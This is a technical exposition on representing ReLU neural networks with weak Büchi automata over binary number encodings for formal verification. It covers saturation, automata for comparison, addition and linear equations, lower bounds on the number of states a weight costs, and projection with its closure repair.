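In base 2, the numbers with two endings are the non-zero fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. In base r, they are the non-zero fractions whose denominator has no prime factors other than those of r, so ⅓ has one ending in base 2 and two in base 3. These numbers are rare among the reals, but they matter because they include all non-zero integers and, in base 2, every non-zero floating-point number that a computer can store. If k tracks each have two possible endings, the tuple has 2ᵏ encodings of the same length.

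### Saturation: all encodings or none

An automaton that represents a set of numbers could in principle accept only some of the encodings of each number. This goes wrong as soon as one negates it. Suppose a network always outputs ½, and we want to verify this. A counterexample would satisfy

N(x) = y ∧ ¬(y = ½)

If the automaton for y = ½ accepts only the encodings that end in 000…, then the automaton for ¬(y = ½) accepts +0•0111…, which also encodes ½. The search for a counterexample then finds one with the output ½.

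Conjunction can also fail, and this error is more dangerous. Suppose an output of ½ is unsafe and the network produces it for some input. If the network's automaton encodes this output only as +0•0111…, and the automaton for unsafe outputs accepts it only as +0•1000…, the two automata have no word in common, so the verifier wrongly reports that the network is safe.

To avoid this, the automaton must be *saturated*, meaning that it accepts either every encoding of a tuple or none, as a real vector automaton does. The automata operations for "or", "and" and "not" then give the right answers. Deleting a track can leave the remaining numbers with padding that only the deleted number needed, so saturation must then be restored.

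With saturated automata, one can also test whether two formulas are equivalent by comparing their minimal automata. Milchior (2017) points out in *A Quasi-Linear Time Algorithm Deciding Whether Weak Büchi Automata Reading Vectors* that infinitely many languages represent the set of non-negative reals, since one can, for example, leave out some of the words that end in 1s. Only one of these languages is saturated. A weak deterministic automaton also has a unique minimal form, so two formulas are equivalent exactly when their minimal saturated automata are the same up to the names of the states. Milchior's algorithm checks whether a minimal weak deterministic automaton is saturated, in time that grows only slightly faster than the automaton's size, so it could help catch bugs in an implementation.

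Some numbers keep two encodings because forbidding endings in 111… would rule out weak automata, which make negation manageable. A word avoids such an ending exactly when it has infinitely many 0s, and the set of these words is, with 0 and 1 exchanged, the standard example of a language without a weak automaton.

Keeping every encoding of a number can make automata much larger, though. For the formula x₁ = x₂ = … = xₖ in the complement encoding, checking that all the digits in each column are equal would take only a few states. But the automaton must also accept ½ with the ending 1000… on some tracks and 0111… on others, so its states must record which tracks have which ending. Eisinger and Klaedtke note that the smallest weak deterministic automaton for this formula is exponential in k. Boigelot observes that even the single point (0, …, 0) needs on the order of 2ᵏ states in this encoding,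 because each zero can be 0⋆000… or 1⋆111….

Eisinger and Klaedtke avoid much of this by treating every word in which some track ends in 111… as a *don't-care word*, which the automaton may accept or reject, whichever makes it smaller. Every tuple still has an encoding that is not a don't-care word, and the automaton must classify those encodings correctly. Negation remains sound because it doesn't matter which don't-care words the automaton accepts, but the emptiness test must ignore them. The formula x₁ = … = xₖ now needs the same number of states for every k.

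Existential quantifiers become harder to handle. The formula x ≠ 0 ∧ x + y = 0 has no solution with y = 0, but its automaton may accept the don't-care word with 1⋆111… for x and 0⋆000… for y. Deleting the track of x leaves 0⋆000…, an ordinary encoding of 0, so the resulting automaton would then wrongly accept y = 0. An extra step has to filter out such words before the track is deleted.

The reduction in size varies widely. On random formulas with four real variables, the automata were only 8.4% smaller on average, but they were 48.5% smaller when the variables had to be integers, which all have dual encodings. Among five formulas describing systems that change continuously over time, the largest final automaton shrank from 196,493 states to 18,196, while another barely changed, from 5,339 to 5,235.

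The method works because adding or removing a finite prefix doesn't change whether a word is a don't-care word. Under this condition, the smallest automaton is essentially unique and quick to compute. *On Minimization and Learning of Deterministic ω-Automata* (2022) explains that, for finite words, only the empty language and the set of all words have this property, so the method has no useful counterpart there.

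### Recognising integers

A number is an integer exactly when its fraction digits are all 0 or all r − 1. In binary, 3 can be written as 011⋆000… or 010⋆111…. After the separator, the automaton for Int(x) therefore reads the first fraction digit of x and moves to one of two accepting states, one that allows only further 0s on that track and one that allows only further 1s. The automaton has five states: these two, a start state, a state for the integer part and a state reached after the separator. It is weak and deterministic. The other tracks can contain any digits. Saturation requires the automaton to accept both endings, because if it accepted only 000…, ¬Int(3) would be true.

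Adding these five states is enough to go from linear real arithmetic to mixed arithmetic, so the rounding formulas for quantised networks, for example, need no new algorithm. Integers are harder to handle with methods that eliminate quantifiers by rewriting the formula. Eisinger and Klaedtke explain that these methods must first extend the language with a floor function and divisibility predicates.

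Finite words are enough to encode integers, but using infinite-word automata for them added little overhead in Eisinger and Klaedtke's experiments, at least with don't-care words. On random formulas restricted to integers, finite-word automata were only 0.6% smaller on average. In a longer computation, on a protocol that keeps processes from using a shared resource at the same time, the infinite-word automata were at most twice as large, and the computation took two to three times as long.

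### The size of the alphabet

With k tracks there are 2ᵏ possible columns of binary digits. The formula for the maximum network has six variables, counting the three hidden values, so its automaton has an alphabet of 64 digit columns. For a network that takes images of 28 × 28 pixels, the inputs alone give 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Even the three-state automaton for well-formed words then has too many transitions to list. In base r there are rᵏ digit columns, which is a good reason to choose base 2.

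The usual solution is to label transitions symbolically. In an automaton with n states, transitions connect at most n² pairs of states, so Sälzer and colleagues suggest storing, for each pair, a compact description of the columns that lead from one state to the other, instead of a separate transition for each column. For instance, the label "the digits on tracks 1 and 2 are equal" covers half of all digit columns, and its length does not depend on k. Not every set of columns has a short description, but many that arise from arithmetic do, because each operation involves only a few tracks.

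Alternatively, one can *serialise* the word by reading the digits in each column one after another. The complement encoding of −13.5 and 20⅔ then begins 10 11 00 01 10 00 ⋆ 11 00 01, with spaces added to show the columns. The alphabet now has r + 1 letters for any number of tracks, but the automaton needs additional states to record its position in a column and the digits it has read there. Boigelot considers a small alphabet essential for efficiency and says that serialised encodings are preferred in practical implementations.

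## Automata for comparison, weighted sums and ReLU

Apart from its quantifiers and connectives, a formula such as φ_N consists of statements that two numbers are equal, that one is at most the other, or that one is a weighted sum of others. Each kind of statement needs an automaton that accepts every encoding of the tuples for which it is true. Sälzer and colleagues build such automata for the sign-and-magnitude encoding, along with one for ReLU, and Bollig reuses most of them. An older construction handles a whole linear equation at once, and we can use it to work out exactly how many states a given weight requires.

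### Equality and order

The automaton for x₁ = x₂ must handle the two signs of zero and numbers with two binary expansions. After reading the same sign on both tracks, it enters state 0, which means that the digits have agreed so far. If it then reads the column 10, with the 1 on the first track, the first number's digits so far exceed the second's by one unit in the current place. The numbers can then be equal only if all remaining digits are 0 in the first and 1 in the second. State +1 represents this situation, and state −1 represents its mirror image.

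| State | Column | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | ++ or −− | 0 |
| start | +− or −+ | zero |
| 0 | 00 or 11 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | +1 |
| 0 | 01 | −1 |
| +1 | 01 | +1 |
| −1 | 10 | −1 |
| zero | 00 | zero |

Every state except the start has two copies, one for the integer part and one for the fraction part, so there are nine states in all. A column of points leads from the first copy to the second. Only the second copies are accepting. If the tracks contain the two encodings of 12, +1100•000… and +1011•111…, the run moves to +1 at the second digit and stays there. If the formula has more variables, the other tracks may contain any digits.

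For x₁ < x₂ with two plus signs, the first column in which the digits differ must be 01, and the columns after it must not all be 10, because then the numbers would be equal. The automaton therefore needs an extra state, "less", which it enters from state −1 on any digit column other than 10 and in which it accepts any further digits. With two minus signs, the tracks swap roles. With −+ the inequality holds unless both numbers are zero, and with +− it never holds. The automaton for x₁ ≤ x₂ is the union of those for < and =.

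Finitely many digits are enough to confirm a true strict inequality but never enough to confirm equality, because later digits can always make the two numbers differ. The states 0, +1 and −1 must therefore be accepting in the automaton for equality and non-accepting in the automaton for <.

### ReLU

ReLU depends on the sign of its input, which is the first letter of the word, so the automaton for y = ReLU(x) can choose between the two cases immediately. If x has a plus sign, it continues like the equality automaton. If x has a minus sign, y must be zero, with either sign, and the digits of x no longer matter. Sälzer and colleagues build the ReLU automaton from the equality automaton by removing the two transitions for a negative x and adding two states, one before the point and one after it, that allow any digits on the track of x but only 0s on the track of y. The result has eleven states.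 It also handles an input of −0 correctly, because ReLU(0) = 0.

An automaton for the absolute value, y = |x|, is even easier to build. In the equality automaton, the label −− leads to state 0 and −+ leads to "zero", so we only need to swap these two labels. Sälzer and colleagues use the absolute value to measure the Manhattan distance in robustness properties.

The ReLU construction also works in the complement encoding, with the first digit as the sign.

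### Adding from the left

Addition on paper goes from right to left, because each column may pass a carry to the column on its left. An infinite word has no right end, and the automaton reads it from the left. Its state therefore records whether the columns it has not yet read must produce a carry.

Suppose they must deliver the carry c, which is 0 or 1, and the next column contains the digits a₁ and a₂ of the summands and the digit s of the sum. If this column in turn receives the carry c′ from its right, it is correct when a₁ + a₂ + c′ = s + 2c. Hence

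c′ = s + 2c − a₁ − a₂

and the automaton rejects the word if this is neither 0 nor 1. For three non-negative numbers, the transitions are as follows, with the digits in the order a₁a₂s:

| Carry due | Columns that lead to 0 | Columns that lead to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101 | 001 |
| 1 | 110 | 010, 100, 111 |

This automaton is deterministic, although such automata are commonly said to guess the carry. The digit of the sum is already on the third track, so there is nothing to guess. The automaton has two states before the point and two accepting states after it.

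A run that stays in state 1 forever, with the carry always due and never arriving, is still correct. For example, 0•0111… + 0•000… = 0•1000… is a true equation, and after the column 001 the automaton stays in state 1, reading 100 forever.

With other signs, one rearranges the equation back into a sum of non-negative numbers. Sälzer and colleagues therefore use three copies of the four-state automaton, with the tracks in different orders. Each copy handles two of the eight sign combinations. The remaining two, ++− and −−+, are possible only if all three numbers are zero.

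This adder never accepts a false sum, but it misses some encodings of true ones. Bollig's example is 1 + 1 = 2 in the form

```
track 1:   +  0 0  •  1 1 1 1 …
track 2:   +  0 0  •  1 1 1 1 …
track 3:   +  1 0  •  0 0 0 0 …
```

The first digit column, 001, requires a carry of one from the columns after it. The second, 000, doubles the required carry, since a carry of one into the twos place is worth two carries into the ones place. The fraction digits can supply a carry of two, because 0•111… + 0•111… = 2, but the automaton has no state for it. It accepts the same sum if the third track is 01•111…. It also has no state for −1, which it would need when the summands are one unit ahead and end in 0s while the sum ends in 1s.

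For any two summands with enough leading zeros, the adder accepts at least one encoding of the sum. To obtain the other encodings, one puts the adder's sum on a fourth track, uses the equality automaton to require that the third and fourth tracks have the same value, and deletes the fourth track. This also covers the sign combinations ++− and −−+, because the equality automaton accepts +0 and −0 as equal.

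The repaired automaton still rejects ½ + ½ = 1 when it is written without integer digits, as •1000…, •1000… and •111…. The only result that the adder accepts for these summands is 1•000…, which needs an integer digit. With a leading zero on each track, the automaton accepts the sum. Bollig adds a closure step that lets the automaton skip leading columns of zeros. Sälzer and colleagues omit this step, which loses some short encodings but no solutions, because the longer encodings are still accepted.

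### Multiplying by doubling and adding

Sälzer and colleagues build multiplication by a constant from equality and addition. To double x, they copy it to an extra track and add the two. Repeating this gives 4x, 8x and so on, each on its own track. To get n·x for an integer n, they add the multiples that correspond to the 1s in the binary form of n. For example, 33 is 100001 in binary, so 33x = x + 32x. For a negative factor, they also swap the sign labels of one track.

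To check y = (n/d)·x for a rational weight n/d, one multiplies y by d and x by n and compares the results, which avoids division. Constants such as biases reduce to the same case, because y equals a nonzero constant c exactly when (1/c)·y = 1, and the encodings of 1 are easy to recognise.

The weakness of this method is that its intermediate automata can be very large. The weight 0.33 = 33/100 needs five doublings for 33x, six for 100y, three additions and one equality test. An automaton that checks all these together must keep the state of each. Even if every doubling and addition needs only four states after the point and the equality test three, there are 4¹⁴ · 3 = 805,306,368 combinations. Most cannot occur, but an implementation must avoid building those. In general, Sälzer and colleagues bound the automaton's size by 2^O(‖c‖), where ‖c‖ = log |n| + log d is roughly the number of bits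 needed to write the weight.

### The running difference

The states of the equality automaton and the adder are numbers that measure the same thing: how far the two sides of an equation are apart, in units of the current place. In the equality automaton this is x₁ − x₂, and in the adder it is x₃ − x₁ − x₂. One can use this difference as the state for any linear equation

a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ = c

with integer coefficients. Rational ones become integers if one multiplies the equation by a common denominator. Wolper and Boigelot, in *On the Construction of Automata from Linear Arithmetic Constraints*, give a detailed account for integer variables, adapting a construction by Boudet and Comon from 1996. Boigelot, Rassart and Wolper (1998), in *On the Expressiveness of Real and Integer Arithmetic Automata*, extended the approach to the reals and found the resulting automata "surprisingly compact".

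The construction relies on the fact that appending a binary digit b to an integer v gives 2v + b. Let L be the value of the left-hand side for the digits read so far. If the next column contains the digits b₁, …, bₖ, then L becomes

L′ = 2L + a₁b₁ + … + aₖbₖ

In the complement encoding, the first column counts negatively, so L starts at −(a₁b₁ + … + aₖbₖ). At the point, the automaton subtracts the right-hand side and continues with e = L − c. After the point, c has only zeros to contribute, so the rule is again

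e′ = 2e + a₁b₁ + … + aₖbₖ

After m fraction digits, e is 2ᵐ times the error in the equation with each number truncated to those digits. If the equation is false, the factor 2ᵐ eventually makes e too large for later digits to correct.

**Claim.** The equation is true exactly when e stays bounded.

*Proof.* Suppose |e| never exceeds some number B. Then the error after m fraction digits is at most B/2ᵐ, which tends to 0. Since the truncated numbers tend to x₁, …, xₖ, the equation is true for x₁, …, xₖ.

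Conversely, suppose the equation is true. After m fraction digits, write the part of xᵢ still to come as tᵢ/2ᵐ, where tᵢ lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if only 0s follow and 1 if only 1s follow. Since the remaining digits must cancel the current error exactly,

e = −(a₁t₁ + … + aₖtₖ)

Let P be the sum of the positive coefficients and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The expression on the right lies between −P and N, so e is bounded. ∎

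The proof also gives the states. The live remainders are the integers from −P to N, since for each of them one can choose t₁, …, tₖ between 0 and 1 that cancel it. If e > N, then e′ ≥ 2e − N > e, so e increases at every step and cannot return to the range. Below −P, it decreases at every step in the same way. An automaton can therefore reject the word as soon as e leaves the range.

After the point, the automaton needs at most P + N + 1 states, all accepting. Before the point, finitely many states suffice, because values of L that are too large in either direction can never return. The automaton is deterministic because the column determines the next value. It is also weak, because no transition leads from a state after the point to one before it, so no component contains both kinds of state. Boigelot and colleagues observed that the automata for linear equations and inequalities are weak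 in this way.

Inequalities need one more state. For a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ ≤ c, a value below −P guarantees that the inequality holds, so the automaton moves to an accepting state that allows any further digits. The live remainders stay accepting because a run that remains among them describes an equality. For <, they become non-accepting.

The live remainders are the same in every base. In base r, the factor 2 becomes r and the digits go up to r − 1, but each tᵢ still lies between 0 and 1. The encoding of signs has a larger effect. In sign-and-magnitude encoding, a minus sign on a track reverses the sign of its coefficient, so each combination of signs needs its own pass.

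### The automaton for z = 3x − 1

Take the equation z = 3x − 1 for non-negative x and z, with a plus sign on both tracks. In the form 3x − z = 1 it has P = 3 and N = 1, so the live remainders after the point are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1. A column with the digits x and z changes e to 2e + 3x − z. The following table gives the next value for each column xz, with a dash where the run dies:

| e | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
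|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | – | – | −3 | – |
| −2 | – | – | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 1 | – | – |

Before the point, the automaton uses the same rule for L = 3x − z, starting from 0. It needs the five values from −2 to 2, and reading the point subtracts 1 from the current value. Including the start state, the automaton has eleven states.

For x = ⅔ and z = 1, the word is

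```
x:   +  0  •  1 0 1 0 1 0 …
z:   +  1  •  0 0 0 0 0 0 …
```

The column 01 takes L from 0 to −1, and the point turns this into e = −2. The column 10 then gives 2·(−2) + 3 = −1, and the column 00 gives 2·(−1) = −2. From here the run alternates between −2 and −1 forever, so the automaton accepts. If z is 0•111… instead, the run alternates between −1 and 0.

For the wrong pair x = 1 and z = 1.5, the word begins with the columns 11 • 01 00. L is 2 after the first column, so e is 1 at the point •. The column 01 keeps e at 1, but 00 would raise it to 2, so the automaton rejects. Each time the error halves, the automaton must read about one more digit to reject.

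The pair x = 1 and z = 2 has four encodings with two integer digits, and each leads to a different remainder:

| x | z | e from the point onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 01•000… | 10•000… | 0 |
| 00•111… | 01•111… | −2 |
| 01•000… | 01•111… | 1 |
| 00•111… | 10•000… | −3 |

From each of the outermost remainders, −3 and 1, the automaton can read only one column, repeated forever. These remainders exist only because some numbers can be written with two different endings. The direct construction thus already includes the encodings that the carry automaton misses. For x₃ − x₁ − x₂ = 0, it gives the remainders −1, 0, 1 and 2, while the plain adder has only 0 and 1.

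### How many states a weight costs

For a weight n/d in lowest terms, with n and d positive, the equation y = (n/d)·x becomes n·x − d·y = 0. Its live remainders are the integers from −n to d, which makes

**n + d + 1**

states after the point. For a negative weight, the range shifts but its length stays the same.

All of these states are necessary. Every remainder occurs because n and d have no common factor, so n·X − d·Y can equal any integer for suitable integers X and Y. Different remainders also need different states. Two prefixes can share a state of a deterministic automaton only if exactly the same continuations complete them to accepted words. This is the *Nerode relation*, which Klaedtke (2008), in *Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé Goes Automatic for Real Addition*, uses to bound the size of automata for arbitrary formulas of real addition. Here, a continuation that cancels the remainder e contributes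 exactly −e, so it cannot cancel any other remainder.

Nondeterminism does not reduce the number of states needed either. Suppose that accepting runs on two words with different remainders were in the same state when those remainders occur. Swapping the rest of the two words would then give accepting runs on two words for which the equation is false. So every Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the encodings of the pairs (x, y) needs at least n + d + 1 states after the point.

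| Weight | Lowest terms | Live remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 3 |
| ⅓ | 1/3 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 12 |
| 0.33 | 33/100 | 134 |
| 0.3333 | 3333/10000 | 13,334 |
| 32-bit float nearest to 0.1 | 13421773/134217728 | 147,639,502 |

The number of states depends on how complicated the weight is as a fraction, not on how large it is. Writing ⅓ as 0.3333 multiplies the number of states by more than 2,500. The last row is the most relevant for real networks, because software stores 0.1 as the nearest fraction whose denominator is a suitable power of 2. This tiny change from 1/10 increases the number of states from 12 to almost 148 million.

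Multiplying by a power of 2 can require a large automaton, even in a binary encoding. For example, multiplying by 1/1024 moves the digits ten places to the right. The automaton reads the tracks for x and y in step, so it must store each digit of x for ten steps until the same digit appears in y. Ten stored digits have 1,024 possible values, and the exact number of remainders is 1 + 1024 + 1 = 1,026.

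Both constructions are therefore exponential in the number of bits of the weight. The direct one never creates the hundreds of millions of combinations that doubling and adding allows for 0.33, and it gives an exact count instead of an upper bound with an unknown constant in the exponent. Deleting the extra tracks of the doubling construction, restoring the missing encodings and minimising the result gives the same 134 states after the point. The lower bound also rules out a smaller automaton for the same set of words, so saving states requires changing the weight or the encoding. For instance, rounding all weights between −1 and 1 to multiples of 1/128 limits each to at most 256 remainders if none is rounded to ±1, but any proof then concerns the rounded network.

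### Comparison with the integer case

Over the integers, the words are finite and the automaton accepts if L = c at the end. Wolper and Boigelot build it backwards from c. A state L has a predecessor (L − a₁b₁ − … − aₖbₖ)/2 for each column that makes this an integer, and the procedure stops when there are no new values. For x − y = 2, the states are 2, 1, 0 and a separate start state. The number of states is at most of the order of log c times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so a large constant raises this bound much less than a large coefficient does.

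The result is minimal apart from a possible rejecting state for the missing transitions, because reading the same digits from two different values of L never leads to the same c. Klaedtke's *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* gives constructions that are also optimal for inequalities, and a lower bound to check against. If the coefficients have no common factor, the minimal automaton for an integer equation needs a separate state for each integer strictly between −P and N. For n·x − d·y = c, that is at least n + d − 1 states, two fewer than the n + d + 1 remainders over the reals.

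The endpoints account for the difference between the two counts. A remainder of −n can disappear only if all remaining digits of x are 1 and all those of y are 0, and a remainder of d only if all those of x are 0 and all those of y are 1. With finitely many digits left, their contribution is always less than one full unit, so neither endpoint can lead to a solution. With infinitely many digits, 0111… reaches the full unit and both endpoints become live. Treating words that end in 1s as don't-care words, as Eisinger and Klaedtke do, would make these two states unnecessary again.

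Klaedtke's results for inequalities also show that a careless construction can produce many more states than necessary. For x − y > 32 over the integers, keeping every value of L between the obvious limits gives 37 states, but the minimal automaton has 13. All values from 17 to 32, for example, can share a state, since any further digit column takes them above 32. Such savings occur when the constant is much larger than the coefficients, but the number of states still depends on the coefficients. The inequality 1025x − 1024y > 0 takes only 29 symbols to write in binary, but its automaton needs at least 2,049 states.

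### A whole neuron

Since the construction works for any number of variables, there is no need to multiply by each weight separately and then add the products. The first neuron of the noisy maximum network computes the weighted sum z = 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, which is the same as

33x₁ + 20x₂ − 100z = 0

This equation has 33 + 20 + 100 + 1 = 154 live remainders. Separate automata for the two weights and the addition would have 134 · 7 · 4 = 3,752 combinations of remainders. The output neuron, with the weights 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97 and the bias 0.07, gives

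24h₁ + 84h₂ + 97h₃ − 100y = −7

and has 306. The bias enters only at the point, where the automaton adds 7, and it creates no further remainders.

The advantage of the direct method grows with the number of inputs, because it adds up the coefficients, while the method with separate automata multiplies their numbers of states. For a neuron with 784 inputs whose weights are multiples of 1/128 between −127/128 and 127/128, and whose bias is also a multiple of 1/128, there are at most 784 · 127 + 128 + 1 = 99,697 live remainders. Separate automata with up to 256 states for each weight could have 256⁷⁸⁴ combinations of states, even before the addition is included. The direct method needs many more states when the common denominator is large. If a single weight has a denominator of 2²⁷, all the other coefficients must be scaled to match, and the output variable alone contributes more than 134 million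 remainders.

The automaton for a neuron is the intersection of the automaton for its weighted sum z and the automaton for h = ReLU(z), both reading the same word. It has one track for each input, one for h, and one for z that no other neuron uses.

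## Joining layers by projecting out intermediate values

An automaton for several layers needs tracks for the values that pass between the layers, as well as for the neurons' weighted sums. A specification involves only the network's inputs and outputs, and φ_N binds everything else with existential quantifiers. The automaton operation for "there exists" is *projection*, which deletes a track.

### Deleting a track

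Projection removes one number's symbol from every transition label and leaves the states unchanged. In the automaton for z = 3x − 1, each state is the running difference between the two sides. After the binary point, state −1 has four transitions, each labelled with a digit of x followed by a digit of z: 00 leads to −2, 01 to −3, 10 to 1 and 11 to 0. After z is projected out, the digit 0 leads to −2 or −3 and the digit 1 leads to 1 or 0, so the automaton, which was deterministic, becomes nondeterministic.

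Deleting the track expresses "there exists" because the new automaton accepts a word exactly when the old one accepts it with some infinite word added on the deleted track. Each transition in an accepting run of the new automaton comes from an old transition with an extra symbol. These symbols form an infinite word for the deleted track, and the old automaton accepts the completed word by passing through the same states. Conversely, every accepting run of the old automaton is also an accepting run of the new one on the word without that track.

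Projection never adds states, and it merges transitions that differ only on the deleted track. A weak automaton stays weak because projection doesn't change which states are connected. Projection also works with symbolic labels. In *Parametric Recognizability over the Integers*, Kaszycki, Mansutti and Starchak (2026) label transitions with formulas of integer arithmetic whose variables stand for single digits. Deleting a track then means putting "there is a digit" in front of each formula, so in binary, quantifying over infinitely many numbers reduces to choosing 0 or 1 at each transition.

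### Rewriting the formula instead

One can also remove a quantifier before building any automaton, by finding an equivalent formula without it. This is *symbolic quantifier elimination*. The formula for y = ReLU(3x − 1) is

∃z. (z = 3x − 1 ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z)))

Here an equation determines z, so one can substitute 3x − 1 for it:

(3x − 1 ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (3x − 1 > 0 ∧ y = 3x − 1)

If z has only lower and upper bounds, a suitable z exists exactly when every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound. For instance, ∃z. (x ≤ z ∧ z ≤ y) becomes x ≤ y. With ten lower and ten upper bounds, the new formula has 100 inequalities.

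But substitution makes the formula grow. It has already turned one copy of 3x − 1 into three, and doing the same for every hidden value of a deep network would lose the brevity of φ_N. Projection does not increase the number of states, but it makes the automaton nondeterministic, so a later negation takes a lot of computation. Boigelot and colleagues also point out that symbolic elimination works for the reals and, since a 1999 result by Weispfenning, for mixed arithmetic, but it does not give each set a unique minimal form, unlike weak deterministic automata.

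The two methods can also work together. Habermehl, Havlena and colleagues (2024), in *Algebraic Reasoning Meets Automata in Solving Linear Integer Arithmetic (Technical Report)*, build automata for integer formulas in which every state is itself a formula, describing what the remaining digits must satisfy. They can then simplify states algebraically as they create them. One of their examples is

∃y. (x − y ≤ 33 ∧ y ≤ 12 ∧ y leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7)

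The first condition is easiest to meet when y is large, and the other two allow y to be at most 9, so the whole formula reduces to x ≤ 42. This simplification applies only once to an input formula, but it can apply to thousands of states in the automaton.

### Short encodings go missing

Deleting a track can leave an automaton that rejects some valid encodings of the remaining values. Boigelot and colleagues illustrate this with the set that contains only the pair (8, 1). In the complement encoding, 8 is 01000, so the 1 next to it must be padded to 00001. Deleting the first track should leave the set {1}, but the resulting automaton accepts only long encodings of 1 and rejects 01⋆000…. Boigelot and colleagues say that it misses all encodings with fewer than five integer digits. This is correct if the encoding of 8 ends in 0s, but 8 can also be encoded as 0111⋆111…, which needs only four integer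 digits.

For numbers ending in 0s, the part of the automaton before the separator looks like this:

```
before:   start –00→ a –10→ b –00→ c –00→ d –01→ e –⋆→ …
after:    start –0→  a –0→  b –0→  c –0→  d –1→  e –⋆→ …
```

State a also has a loop for extra padding, labelled 00 before the deletion and 0 after it. Every path from the start to e still has at least five steps, although the number that required them has been deleted.

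Projecting out a value can remove only short encodings of the values that remain. Suppose the automaton is saturated and accepts the pair (x, y). Any encoding of y with enough integer digits for x can be paired with an encoding of x of the same length, so the automaton still accepts it after x is projected out. The fractional part causes no loss because it is infinitely long for every number. For each y in the projected set, the new automaton therefore accepts all encodings whose integer part is long enough, with either ending.

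Bollig fixes this with a *closure* operation. If the automaton accepts a word with columns of 0s directly after the signs, the closed automaton also accepts the word with any number of those columns removed. Bollig leaves the construction as an exercise. One solution is to find, for each transition that reads the signs, all the states reachable from its target by reading columns of 0s, and add a transition with the same signs from the initial state to each of these states.

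In the complement encoding, the same method works with repetitions of the first column in place of the 0s. In the example, it adds transitions labelled 0 from the start to b, c and d. The automaton can then read 01 by going from the start to d and then to e. The repair adds no states. It also creates no cycles, because no transition leads back to the initial state, so the automaton remains weak. Boigelot and colleagues restore saturation with existing algorithms for finite words, which apply because the automaton behaves like a finite-word automaton until it reaches the separator.

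The problem also occurs with integers. Habermehl and colleagues give a similar example with 7 and −4, where −4 needs three digits but 7 needs four. They write numbers from right to left, so the sign comes last and the repair changes which transitions are accepting. *Automata Terms in a Lazy WSkS Decision Procedure (Technical Report)* (2019) describes the same effect in a logic about sets of positions in a tree, where projection can miss the smaller trees that encode a solution.

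### When the repair matters

An emptiness test does not need the repair, because every number tuple in the projected set keeps its long encodings. The automaton therefore accepts some word exactly when it did before projection. For a purely existential sentence, one could skip the projections and test the automaton with all its tracks for emptiness.

Union, intersection and further projections are safe too. If each of two automata accepts all sufficiently long encodings of a tuple, so does their intersection.

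Complementation, however, turns a missing encoding into a wrong answer. Consider a network with a single neuron that computes N(x) = x/8. It is surjective, since the input 8y gives the output y. To check this, a verifier looks for a counterexample

∃y. ¬∃x. N(x) = y

Only the input 8 produces the output 1. In sign and magnitude, 8 needs more than one integer digit, so after the track of x is projected out, the automaton rejects the word +1•000…. The complement accepts this word, and the verifier wrongly reports that no input produces the output 1. Bollig therefore applies the closure after every projection, before any complementation.

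According to *Automatic Theorem Proving in Walnut* (2016), the theorem prover Walnut skipped the repair for formulas that mix numbers written left to right with numbers written right to left. Users therefore had to be very cautious with quantifiers in such formulas.

The projection lemma of Sälzer and colleagues only changes the labels and does not include the closure step either. This affects their network automata because hidden values can need more digits than the inputs and outputs. For the inputs 3 and −3, the maximum network outputs 3, and two binary integer digits are enough for all three numbers. But its first neuron computes 3 − (−3) = 6, which needs three digits. Without the closure, the automaton rejects the two-digit encoding of this correct result. Sälzer and colleagues use their automata only for emptiness tests, so their verification results still hold, but such an automaton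 has to be closed before it is complemented.

### From neurons to layers to networks

Sälzer and colleagues assemble the automaton for a network in three stages.

For a neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₘ, each product aᵢ·xᵢ has its own track, as do the bias and the weighted sum. Automata for multiplication, addition and ReLU check that these values are consistent. Projection then removes every track except those of the inputs and the output.

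All neurons in a layer read the same inputs, and each has its own output track. The layer's automaton is the intersection of its neurons' automata.

Suppose one automaton describes the first layers, with inputs x and outputs z, and another describes the next layer, with inputs z′ and outputs y. Their *relation composition* is the set of all pairs (x, y) such that, for some z, the first automaton accepts (x, z) and the second accepts (z, y). To build it, Sälzer and colleagues put x, z, z′ and y on separate tracks and intersect the two automata with an equality automaton for each pair zᵢ and z′ᵢ. Then they delete the tracks of z and z′.

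The equality automata are needed only if the two layers might encode the same value differently. If both layers' automata are saturated, they can share a track, which avoids a nine-state equality test for every neuron between the layers.

Intersecting weak automata is simpler than intersecting general Büchi automata. In both cases, the intersection is built from pairs of states, one from each automaton. Two general Büchi automata might never visit their accepting states at the same step, even when both accept, so the intersection needs extra states to track which automaton must visit an accepting state next. In a weak automaton, an accepting run eventually stays among accepting states, so two accepting runs are both in accepting states from some point on. It is therefore enough to mark a pair as accepting when both of its members are, and the resulting automaton is also weak.

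Composing one layer at a time also limits the number of tracks. A network with 100 inputs and ten layers of 100 neurons has 1,100 input and neuron values, but the composition step needs at most 400 tracks at once, for x, z, z′ and y. Bollig instead gives every term in the formula a track, intersects all the automata and deletes tracks afterwards. This makes the correctness proof uniform for all formulas but the alphabet much larger.

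### The size of the network automaton

Theorem 1 of Sälzer and colleagues states that for every ReLU network N there is a weak Büchi automaton of size 2^O(‖N‖) that represents exactly the pairs (x, y) with N(x) = y. The size ‖N‖ is the sum of log |n| + log d over all weights and biases n/d.

This measure needs a correction, because a weight of 1 or −1 has size 0. Suppose a layer computes hᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) for k inputs. If missing connections also count as 0, the layer has size 0 for every k. But after reading the signs, its automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states to record which inputs are negative, since hᵢ is 0 for those and xᵢ for the others. Bollig's definition of the length of a fraction avoids this problem by adding constants, so that even 0 and 1 have positive length. With such a measure, the proof goes as follows.

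*Proof.* For a single neuron, the automaton for each product aᵢ·xᵢ has at most 2^(c·‖aᵢ‖) states for some constant c, and the same holds for the bias. Each addition contributes a constant factor, and so does the ReLU. An intersection has at most the product of its parts' state counts, so the exponents add. Since every weight has positive size, increasing c absorbs the constant factors from the additions and the ReLU. The neuron's automaton therefore has at most 2^(c·s) states, where s is the total size of its weights and bias. Deleting the hidden tracks does not change this number.

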